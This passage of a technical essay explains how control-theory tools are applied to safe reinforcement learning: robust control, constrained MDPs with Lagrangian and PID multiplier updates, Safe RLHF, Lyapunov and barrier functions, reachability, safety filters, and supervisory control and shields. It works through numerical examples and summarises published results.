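*The driver and the engineer* (2020), which Doyle co-wrote, proposes dividing the work between reinforcement learning, which it compares to a racing driver, and robust control, which it compares to the engineer who builds and maintains the car. Even if a learned policy controls the plant, robust control can show which sensors and actuators the plant needs and help diagnose failures. For example, on the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), if the actuator cannot push harder than 1, no policy can shrink a gap larger than 5, because without control such a gap grows by more than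 1 at every step. More training would not help, and the engineer would have to install a stronger actuator.

In his March 2026 lecture, *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht is less hopeful about a middle ground. He criticises AI researchers for building first and patching bugs later, and for expecting systems to become more robust as they become more capable. He also criticises control theorists for demanding advanced mathematics before anyone builds anything. Robust control is computationally demanding and conceptually difficult, and Recht is not sure that his university, Berkeley, ever teaches it. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

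Recht calls LQR's stability margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they disappear when the controller has to estimate the state. This goes slightly too far, because the margins are real when the controller can measure the whole state. His point about pilot programmes is also hard to apply to rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure probability is below 1.2 per cent, the level at which action A stops being worthwhile, a tester needs about 250 trials without a failure. For a probability of one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

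## Constrained reinforcement learning and the feedback loop inside it

Robust control deals with errors in the model, but it still puts everything the designer cares about into one cost. Constrained learning treats safety as a separate limit, usually in the form of a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total of a separate cost, such as collisions, and *d* is the limit on that cost. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route with a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 50, and a slow route with a reward of 4 and no cost. If the limit is 25, the best policy is to choose between the routes at random with equal probability, for an expected reward of 7.

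The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman published in operations research journals and worked on communication networks, where an operator may want to maximize traffic while keeping the average delay below a limit. Learning researchers openly borrowed the framework. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) credits Altman and notes that linear programming solves the problem when the model is known and has finitely many states. It does not cite Vivek Borkar, a control theorist who had published a learning algorithm for these problems in *Systems & Control Letters* in 2005.

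### A price for exceeding the limit

Most learning algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one:

maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". For the delivery robot, the two routes are equally good when the multiplier is 0.12, since 10 − 50 × 0.12 = 4. The robot always takes the fast route when the multiplier is below 0.12 and the slow route when it is above.

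Designers rarely know the right price in advance, and a bad guess can ruin the policy. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed price of 1 it ignored the zone, and with a price of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The Lagrangian method therefore adjusts the price during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

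The multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constant K sets how fast the multiplier changes.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues found that this rule often corrected too much or too little. Around iteration 350, for instance, the four-legged robot learned to run, and its cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its cost limit but could sharply reduce its reward.

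Their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update. It predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the best nearby policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If each update solves this problem exactly, the true expected cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions could change future cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140, which is little comfort if the limit is 25. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations that the proof leaves out. The experiments were more encouraging, since CPO quickly brought the cost close to the limit on every task and generally kept it there.

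Two years later, a larger comparison gave a different ranking. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks that test whether agents respect constraints while learning. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration. The suite has 18 environments, plus nine for debugging, according to the technology site Packt Hub. In a typical task, a robot has 1,000 steps to reach a series of goals and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with multipliers added. The simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

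The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, followed by methods based on CPO, but the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward on robot arms.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The simple rule remained popular even though its costs oscillated. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the oscillation by treating training itself as a closed loop. The plant is the learning algorithm, the measured output is the policy's cost, and the multiplier is the control input. Apart from the floor at zero, repeating the update gives

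λ = λ₀ + K × (sum of all past differences between cost and limit)

Control engineers call this integral control because the controller acts on the accumulated error. It removes lasting errors well but reacts late. The accumulated error keeps growing until the cost falls back to the limit, so the multiplier peaks just when the penalty should be easing off.

Suppose, for example, that learning to earn more reward raises the cost by 10 per iteration, while the penalty lowers it by 10 times the multiplier. The limit is 25 and K is 0.02. The last column shows the effect of adding 0.05 times the current excess to the multiplier.

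| Iteration | Cost, integral control | Multiplier, integral control | Cost, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.6 | 38 |
| 4 | 47 | 1.5 | 34 |
| 6 | 35 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 8 | 15 | 1.8 | 25 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.2 | 24 |
| 14 | 26 | 0.0 | 25 |

Under integral control, the cycle then repeats indefinitely. The multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, the same 90-degree lag that Stooke and colleagues saw in their training runs. The cost averages about 25 over a full cycle, although the policy exceeds the limit for roughly half of it.

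In continuous time, the equations for the policy's parameters *x* are those of a weight on a spring:

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + αg∇g = 0

Here *g* is the cost minus the limit, ∇g is the direction in which *g* rises fastest, α is the multiplier's learning rate, and the matrix A acts as friction. With too little friction, the weight swings back and forth. John Platt and Alan Barr analysed this equation and noted the oscillations in 1988. Later convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent can go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

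### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a PID controller, one of the most widely used designs in industry. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. In the spring equation, it adds friction by changing the matrix A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, where β is the strength of the proportional term. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can increase the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

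The plain rule oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym environments the paper tested. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations, including on a hard Doggo task with limits from 50 to 200, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the paper's example. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Proportional control achieved combinations of high reward and few violations that no setting of the plain rule had matched. The paper reports these results as graphs, and each point in the main comparison averages four runs.

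This is the clearest case of researchers using control theory to diagnose a fault in a learning algorithm. Achiam and Abbeel had recorded the symptom in 2017 and designed a more complicated algorithm to avoid it. Stooke and colleagues used control theory to identify the cause, which led them to a change of a few lines. They borrowed the rule knowingly, citing the control literature on PID, but to their knowledge nobody had used such a rule for a learned multiplier before. They acknowledge that a penalty method from 1969, which adds the square of the violation to the objective, has a similar damping effect.

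### How well the remedy works

Other researchers have had mixed results with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the plain rule, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that PID adds settings to tune, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the plain rule. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that PID can reduce oscillations but needs careful tuning to perform consistently better.

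Control engineers would recognise this problem, because a PID controller tuned for one plant may work badly on another. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) adjusts the gains during training, using strong control early to reduce violations and weaker control near the limit to prevent oscillation.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, applied a newer control technique, active disturbance rejection control, which estimates and cancels the combined effect of everything the model omits. On a task in which a simulated car pushes an object, TRPO exceeded the limit 54.9 per cent of the time during training with the plain rule, 44.8 per cent with PID and 29.1 per cent with the new method. On a racing-car task, a different learning algorithm, DDPG, hardly improved, exceeding the limit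 71.4, 72.1 and 68.4 per cent of the time respectively.

Part of the new method's improvement comes from starting with an easier limit, equal to the current cost, and lowering it smoothly to the real one. Its update has the same three terms as PID, applied to this moving limit, plus a correction for how the limit moves. In a test with PPO, removing the moving limit raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for PID. A gradual limit suits training in a simulator, but with a physical robot the early violations would happen in the real world.

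Lagrange multipliers are also used outside reinforcement learning. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses proportional and integral control to update them in tasks such as training classifiers to meet fairness constraints. It also examines why momentum, a common way to speed up training, fails for multipliers.

### What an average limit permits

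Even a perfectly tuned multiplier enforces only the designer's limit on the expected total cost per episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in 95 of every 100 episodes and 500 in the other five has an average cost of 25, so it meets a limit of 25 even if each cost of 500 means a wrecked robot.

Measurements in *Saute RL* from a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal show how much an average can hide:

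| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1 episode in 10 | Cost exceeded in 1 episode in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID-controlled multiplier had a lower average cost than the plain multiplier, but its worst episodes had higher costs. Sauté, the method the paper proposes, includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's state, so the agent can act differently when little of the budget is left.

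Averages also hide danger within an episode. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, point out that a self-driving car must keep a safe distance at all times, because a collision can happen in a single step. If a car has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a collision at each of 1,000 steps, and each collision has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is only 1, but the chance of at least one collision is 63 per cent.

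Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter condition:

P(the state is in the safe set at every step from 1 to M) ≥ 1 − p

In this example, the probability of staying safe throughout is about 37 per cent, so the car fails the test for any *p* below 0.63. Engineers can enforce such step-by-step conditions with tools such as Lyapunov and barrier functions, which control engineers developed for stability and safety.

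### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied the constrained formulation to this process and called the result Safe RLHF. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The team used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. The language model then learned to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The multiplier on the cost rose whenever the recent average exceeded that limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

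Negative costs make the averaging problem worse, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −2 and 10 have a cost of +15, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. Xiyue Peng and colleagues called this "safety compensation" and proposed applying the constraint to each prompt separately.

In 2025 Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues addressed the uncertainty in the measured average. They trained the language model against a deliberately strict limit, then accepted it only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost passed a separate safety test. This guards against accepting a model because of a lucky sample, but since the test is on the average, a model that gives a few very harmful answers can still pass.

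Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang co-wrote both Safe RLHF and the 2026 paper on active disturbance rejection. Zhang and colleagues mention language models as an application of reinforcement learning but tested their controller only on simulated robots and vehicles.

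## Lyapunov functions, reachability and barrier functions in learning systems

A limit on average cost still allows an occasional crash. Control engineers can rule out crashes with Lyapunov functions, reachability analysis or barrier functions, as long as their model of the system is right. Each method turns a question about the system's whole future into a condition on its next action.

Learning researchers deliberately took Lyapunov functions, reachability and barrier functions from control theory. They cite the control literature, and control theorists co-wrote several of their papers. Claire Tomlin co-wrote a standard 2005 paper on reachability and a 2019 paper that adapts it to reinforcement learning. Aaron Ames, who helped develop the modern form of barrier functions, co-wrote a 2025 paper on training robots with them.

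### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion. The engineer looks for a function W that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x)

Here *f* gives the next state and π is the policy. For the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) under the policy u = −0.7x, x² is a Lyapunov function. When x starts at 10, x² falls from 100 to 25 to 6.25. For mechanical systems, engineers often start with the system's energy as a candidate function.

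W may fall in only part of the state space. The weak actuator described earlier cannot push harder than 1, so only gaps below 5 can shrink. These gaps form a region of attraction, meaning a plant that starts there stays there and eventually reaches the target.

According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025), Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto published the earliest use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning in 2002. Their agent chose when to switch between controllers instead of choosing forces directly. Perkins and Barto had used Lyapunov functions to design the controllers so that switching between them in any order was safe. The agent could therefore experiment freely, and on a simulated pendulum it also learned faster. However, someone had to design the controllers first, and the agent could only combine their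 existing behaviors.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues let the agent change its policy. They say their work extends control-theoretic results on Lyapunov stability. The agent starts with a policy that works near the target and a statistical model that gives a range for each prediction. It certifies a state only if W would fall even at the unfavourable end of the range, and it collects data only at certified states.

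In the plant with the limited actuator, the certified region grows as the agent learns the coefficient. If the agent knows only that the coefficient is between 1.1 and 1.3, then in the worst case a full push turns a gap of *x* into 1.3*x* − 1, which is smaller than *x* only for gaps below 3.3. Once measurements narrow the range to between 1.18 and 1.22, the agent can certify gaps up to 4.5, close to the true limit of 5.

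No computer can check every state, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and require W to fall by an extra Lτ at each grid point. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid, and L bounds how much the fall in W can change per unit of distance. If W is the size of the gap, L is about 3 for this plant. Even if the agent knows the coefficient exactly, it can certify gaps only up to 3.5 with τ = 0.1 and up to 4.8 with τ = 0.01. A finer grid certifies a larger region but takes more computation, and the amount grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

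In their experiment, the method improved a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided that the plant has no random disturbances or sudden jumps in its behaviour, the true dynamics lie within the model's stated ranges, and someone supplies a suitable W and a safe starting policy.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes supply W as a by-product. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's expected total cost as W, which can prove stability here as it does for LQR. This argument can fail when future costs are discounted. With the earlier weights of Q = 0.56 and R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.2, the best policy for the one-number plant is about u = −0.16x, and the gap then grows by 4 per cent at every step. Such a severe discount is unusual, but the example shows that a policy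 can be optimal for a discounted cost and still be unstable.

In 2018 Yinlam Chow and colleagues used the term "Lyapunov function" for something weaker. They worked on constrained Markov decision processes with a cost limit d₀. As Kushwaha and Biron describe the method, it looks for a function that satisfies

W(x) ≥ c(x) + E[W(x′)] and W(x₀) ≤ d₀

where c(x) is the cost of the current step, x₀ is the starting state and x′ is the next state. W works like a remaining budget. If the budget is 25 and the current step costs 5, the expected budget afterwards can be at most 20. This lets an agent check the constraint one step at a time, but the constraint is still on an average.

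### Reachability and the safety value

Reachability analysis asks from which states a controller can still avoid failure. Let m(x) be the margin of safety in state *x*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failure. The safety value is the best achievable minimum margin over time:

V(x) = max over policies of { min over t ≥ 0 of m(x(t)) }

The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

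Suppose a car is 50 m from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so its safety value is 50 − 40 = 10 m. At 25 m/s it would need 62.5 m, so the safety value would be −12.5 m and no driver could prevent the crash, even though the car would still be 50 m from the wall.

An agent that maximizes a sum of rewards can prefer a route that includes a collision. Suppose one route has margins of 5, 5, −1, 5 and 5 m, where the negative margin is a collision, and another has a margin of 2 m at all five points. If the reward is the margin, the agent prefers the first route, by 19 to 10. Comparing the minimum margins instead favors the second route, by 2 to −1.

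Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published the standard formulation of reachability analysis in 2005. They treated the problem as a game in continuous time, in which an opponent can choose the disturbances, and described its outcome with a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation. Engineers usually solve it numerically on a grid of states, which is practical only for systems with few state variables.

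In discrete time and without disturbances, the safety value satisfies a recursion much like Bellman's:

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of V(x′) }

The similarity suggests learning V by trial and error, as Q-learning does for rewards. However, the usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on a discount factor, which this recursion lacks. In 2019 Jaime Fisac, Tomlin and colleagues added one:

V(x) = (1 − γ)m(x) + γ min{ m(x), max over u of V(x′) }

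Learning algorithms can use the recursion when γ is below 1, but it then overestimates safety. Suppose the current margin is 5 m and the best next state has a value of −1 m, so a crash is certain. With γ = 0.8, the formula gives +0.2, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, it gives −0.94, so γ must be close to 1 for the result to be useful.

### Barrier functions and the braking car

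If the safe set is known, a controller could let the agent act freely inside it and intervene only at the boundary. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo proved the theorem behind this idea, which says that a system stays inside a set if its motion does not point outwards anywhere on the boundary. For a function *h* that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, this condition requires d*h*/dt ≥ 0 wherever *h* = 0.

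For the car, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the maximum braking rate. Then

h = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, the same 10 m as before. Nagumo's condition would let the car coast for half a second, covering those 10 m, and then require full braking. Any delay at that point would cause a crash.

Control barrier functions, which Ames and colleagues set out in an influential 2017 paper, make the controller react earlier. They require

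dh/dt ≥ −αh

throughout the safe set, where α is a rate that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

If the car brakes at a rate *b*, the distance falls by *v* per second and the speed by *b* per second, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/a = −20 + 4b

With α = 1 per second, the condition is −20 + 4b ≥ −10, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the learned policy outputs no braking, the controller brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the policy outputs 3 m/s², the controller applies it unchanged. After one second of braking at the required minimum, the car is travelling at about 16.7 m/s with 3.7 m of margin left, and the required braking has risen to 3.9 m/s². At h = 0, the condition becomes −v + vb/a ≥ 0, which requires the full 5 m/s².

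The value of α determines how cautious the controller is. In the starting position, α = 0.5 would require braking at 3.75 m/s², while α = 2 would still allow the car to coast.

A component that corrects actions in this way is a safety filter. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The solution is the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Researchers have since built similar filters, called shields, for systems with discrete states, and others for the text that language models produce.

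The proof holds only if *h* and the model behind it are accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs all 50 m to stop. A filter designed for a dry road would calculate a margin of 10 m, brake at 2.5 m/s² and hit the wall. The controller must also measure distance and speed accurately and react quickly, since the proof assumes that it can correct the action at every instant.

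Finding a valid *h* is often the hardest part. The obvious candidate, the distance *d* to the wall, fails because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. With *h* = *d* and α = 1, the condition is *v* ≤ *d*, which allows a car at 20 m/s to coast until it is 20 m from the wall, even though it needs 40 m to stop.

Some filters combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, so that the plant avoids danger and makes progress towards its target. Kushwaha and Biron report that these combined methods have been the most active part of this research since 2022. The barrier and Lyapunov conditions can conflict, for instance if the target is on the other side of an obstacle. Designers usually keep the barrier condition strict and let the controller violate the Lyapunov condition with a penalty. Some also allow violations of the barrier condition with a penalty, so that the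 filter always has a solution, but safety is then no longer a strict requirement.

### Learning with a safety filter

Richard Cheng and colleagues, including the control theorist Richard Murray, combined a barrier filter with reinforcement learning in 2019. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and on cars following one another. In one version, the filter added the smallest correction that made the agent's proposed action safe. In another, the agent also kept the corrections from earlier rounds of training, so each new policy built on behaviour the filter had already corrected, which made learning more efficient.

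According to Kushwaha and Biron, methods that filter every action typically have few or no violations after training, while methods that only add the barrier to the reward have violation rates of 1 to 10 per cent. They present these figures as a rough guide because the studies used different tasks and measures.

A filter can also keep an agent from learning to avoid unsafe actions. If the filter brakes whenever the agent tries to drive into a wall, and the agent still collects its reward, the agent has no incentive to stop trying. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines the filter with a penalty, aiming to train a policy that no longer needs the filter. During training, the filter corrects unsafe actions, and the agent loses reward for violating the barrier condition and for proposing actions far from the corrected ones.

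They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

| Training method | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| neither | not reported | 51.4% |

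The agent trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem, but switching off the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. In tests without the filter, training with both the filter and the penalty was hardly better than training with the penalty alone. The difference was larger when random disturbances of about 20 per cent of the maximum speed affected the robot, with success rates of 91.7 per cent after training with both and 87.6 per cent after training with the penalty alone.

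Yang and colleagues removed the filter because they wanted to control a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has limited computing power and noisy sensors. With a policy trained in simulation, the real robot avoided obstacles even when following its commands would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier method stumbled. The paper gives no failure rate for these demonstrations.

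The barrier theory applied to a simplified model of the humanoid. For obstacle avoidance, the model assumed that the robot could set its velocity directly, which made the distance to an obstacle a valid barrier. Distance stops being a valid barrier once a vehicle needs time to slow down, as in the car example. The theory therefore supports the training method but does not prove that the humanoid is safe.

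### Simulating an escape route

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the filter permanently and avoid having to find a formula for *h*. They use a technique from control engineering, the backup control barrier function. At each state, the controller simulates what would happen if it switched to a fixed backup policy. The state counts as safe if the backup policy would bring the plant to a small base region within a set time without failing on the way. A simple linear controller can then keep the plant there indefinitely, and engineers can prove this for the small region alone. The barrier is

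h(x) = min{ lowest margin on the way to the base region, margin inside the base region at the end }

This is similar to the safety value in reachability analysis, except that it uses a particular policy rather than the best one. For example, if the car's backup policy brakes at only 4 m/s², the controller calculates a final margin of 0 m instead of 10 m. A poor backup policy makes the controller too cautious, but not unsafe.

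Yun and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to find a better backup policy. The agent receives a reward only if it reaches the base region safely, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes. A second agent then learns the actual task, with the filter as the last layer of its policy network. Because the training algorithm can calculate how the filter changes each action, the agent learns to perform well with the filter in place.

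In the harder of Yun and colleagues' two tests, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that was partly above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test flights for each resulting policy. The position error in the table is an average over the middle half of the results.

| Method | Flights without a violation | Position error |
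|---|---|---|
| learning with a Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CBF-RL with the filter on | 100% | 3.71 m |
| backup filter, hand-designed policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| backup filter, learned policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned backup policy could rescue the quadrotor from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. The improvement was largest near the ceiling, which explains why the quadrotor could follow the loop more closely. The comparison puts CBF-RL at a disadvantage, because the barrier Yun and colleagues gave it could correct the thrust but not the rotation.

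An agent trained with only a filter broke the limit on every flight once the filter was removed. As in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, it had not learned to be safe on its own. When the agent was trained without the filter and the filter was added afterwards, every flight was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse.

Choosing an action took 0.62 milliseconds. The proof requires an exact model of a plant with no random disturbances, and a starting state from which the backup policy works. Yun and colleagues had such a model because they tested the method only in simulation. If a real vehicle had weaker brakes than the model assumes, the simulation would make every escape look easier than it is.

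### When the certificate is a trained network

The learned backup policy in this design does not weaken the proof, because the controller tests the policy in simulation before relying on it. Other researchers train a neural network as the Lyapunov or barrier function itself, so they don't have to find a formula. But the guarantee requires the function's condition to hold throughout the safe set, and training checks it only at sampled states.

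For example, suppose a network learns the car's stopping distance from two data points, 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s, and extends the trend in a straight line. At 30 m/s it predicts 70 m, but the true distance is 90 m. If the car is 80 m from the wall, the network gives a margin of +10 m when the true margin is −10 m. A filter that uses the network would let the car crash, even though the network fits its training data perfectly.

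In 2021, Ya-Chien Chang and a colleague trained a neural network as a Lyapunov function by penalising it whenever its output was negative, increased along a trajectory or was not zero at the target. Kushwaha and Biron warn that functions learned this way can appear valid on the states the current policy visits and fail elsewhere. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing and may visit new states.

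One remedy is to search systematically for states where a network violates the required conditions. In 2024 Udayan Mandal and colleagues used a program that finds such states, adds them to the training data and retrains the network, repeating this until it finds no more. If the search covers every state, this restores the guarantee for the modelled plant, but such a search is too slow for most large networks and plants.

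Kaypak and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee. Their agent learns both the barrier function and the model of the plant, using a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. When planning, it discards any trajectory on which the barrier is expected to fall too quickly. They then limit the probability that the plant leaves the set where *h* is at least zero. An earlier theorem limits the probability of leaving within K steps to

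(ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) × e^λ, with λ = κᴷh(x₀)/δ and ξ = σ√K/δ

Here κ is the smallest fraction of *h* that must remain, on average, after each step, σ is the standard deviation of the random change in *h*, and δ is the most *h* can fall below its expected value in one step.

Suppose *h* starts at its maximum of 1, κ is 1 and σ is 0.05. The network's output is always between −1 and 1, so δ can be 2, and the limit for 100 steps is 48 per cent. Kaypak and colleagues derived a tighter limit that accounts for how rare large disturbances are. With normally distributed disturbances, it is about 21 per cent in this example.

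Both limits assume that the barrier condition holds for the real plant, but the agent can check it only on its learned model. They also concern the set that the network classifies as safe, so they do not account for unsafe states wrongly included in that set.

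## Supervisory control of discrete-event systems and shields

Barrier functions suit plants whose state changes smoothly, such as a braking car. Control engineers call a plant that changes in jumps a discrete-event system. A factory line is one example, because its state changes when a part arrives, a robot picks it up, or a machine breaks down. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of how a supervisor can control such systems. About thirty years later, computer scientists built a device very similar to this supervisor for learning agents and called it a shield.

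### What a supervisor can forbid

Ramadge and Wonham described the plant as a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) uses a coffee machine as an example. When a customer presses the button, the machine goes from idle to busy. While busy, it can grind beans, brew, or deliver the cup, and nothing in the machine itself prevents it from brewing before grinding the beans.

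A supervisor observes each event and then disables some of the events that could come next. Some events, such as the customer pressing the button, are uncontrollable, meaning that the supervisor cannot disable them. Suppose the owner permits two recipes, one with one grinding step and two brewing steps, and the other with two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the button press, the supervisor disables brewing and delivery. After one grinding step, it allows both grinding and brewing, and the model does not specify which the machine does. After a second grinding step, it disables grinding. The supervisor never makes the machine do anything, so Ehlers and colleagues compare it to a parent who can only take options away.

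If grinding were uncontrollable, no supervisor could enforce the recipes, because a third grinding step would always be possible. A specification is controllable if, for every sequence of events *s* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

s is permitted and su is possible in the plant ⟹ su is permitted

When a specification fails this test, Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), look for the largest part of it that passes. In terms of states, the method has three steps:

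1. Remove every state that violates the specification.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
3. Remove every state from which the plant can no longer finish its task, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

An example in Ehlers and colleagues shows why the steps have to repeat. In factory terms, a part arrives at a press and the press closes on it, which finishes the job. A second part may then arrive while the press is closed, which the specification forbids. The supervisor can stop the press from closing but cannot stop parts from arriving. The method first removes the state with the second part, then the state with the closed press, because an arrival there would violate the specification. The state with one part waiting can now never lead to a finished job, so the method removes it too. Finally, it removes the initial state, because the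 supervisor cannot prevent the first arrival. No states are left, which proves that no acceptable supervisor exists.

If some states survive, they define the least restrictive supervisor, which disables an event only when necessary. This supervisor is unique because, for any two acceptable supervisors, a third can safely permit everything that either permits.

Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that computer scientists at first found the theory trivial, while control specialists found it irrelevant. One reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper was accepted only by the third journal it was sent to. The number of states was a more lasting problem, because ten machines with five states each have about 10 million joint states, and each further machine multiplies that number by five. The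 theory is also much harder to apply when the supervisor cannot observe some events. A single least restrictive supervisor may then not exist, and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that the problem is intractable in general. He noted that dynamic programming solves it easily when the supervisor observes every event.

### From circuits to learning agents

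Shields come from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that began in 1957 when the logician Alonzo Church asked how to derive a circuit automatically from a logical specification. By the late 1980s, researchers treated this problem as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and a correct design is a winning strategy for the system.

Synthesising a whole system requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the system itself. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed synthesising only a shield, a small component that corrects an existing circuit's outputs when they break a few critical rules. In one test, they planted a rare bug that made a traffic-light controller switch the green light directly from a farm road to a highway. The shield turned both lights red for one step and then let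 the controller continue.

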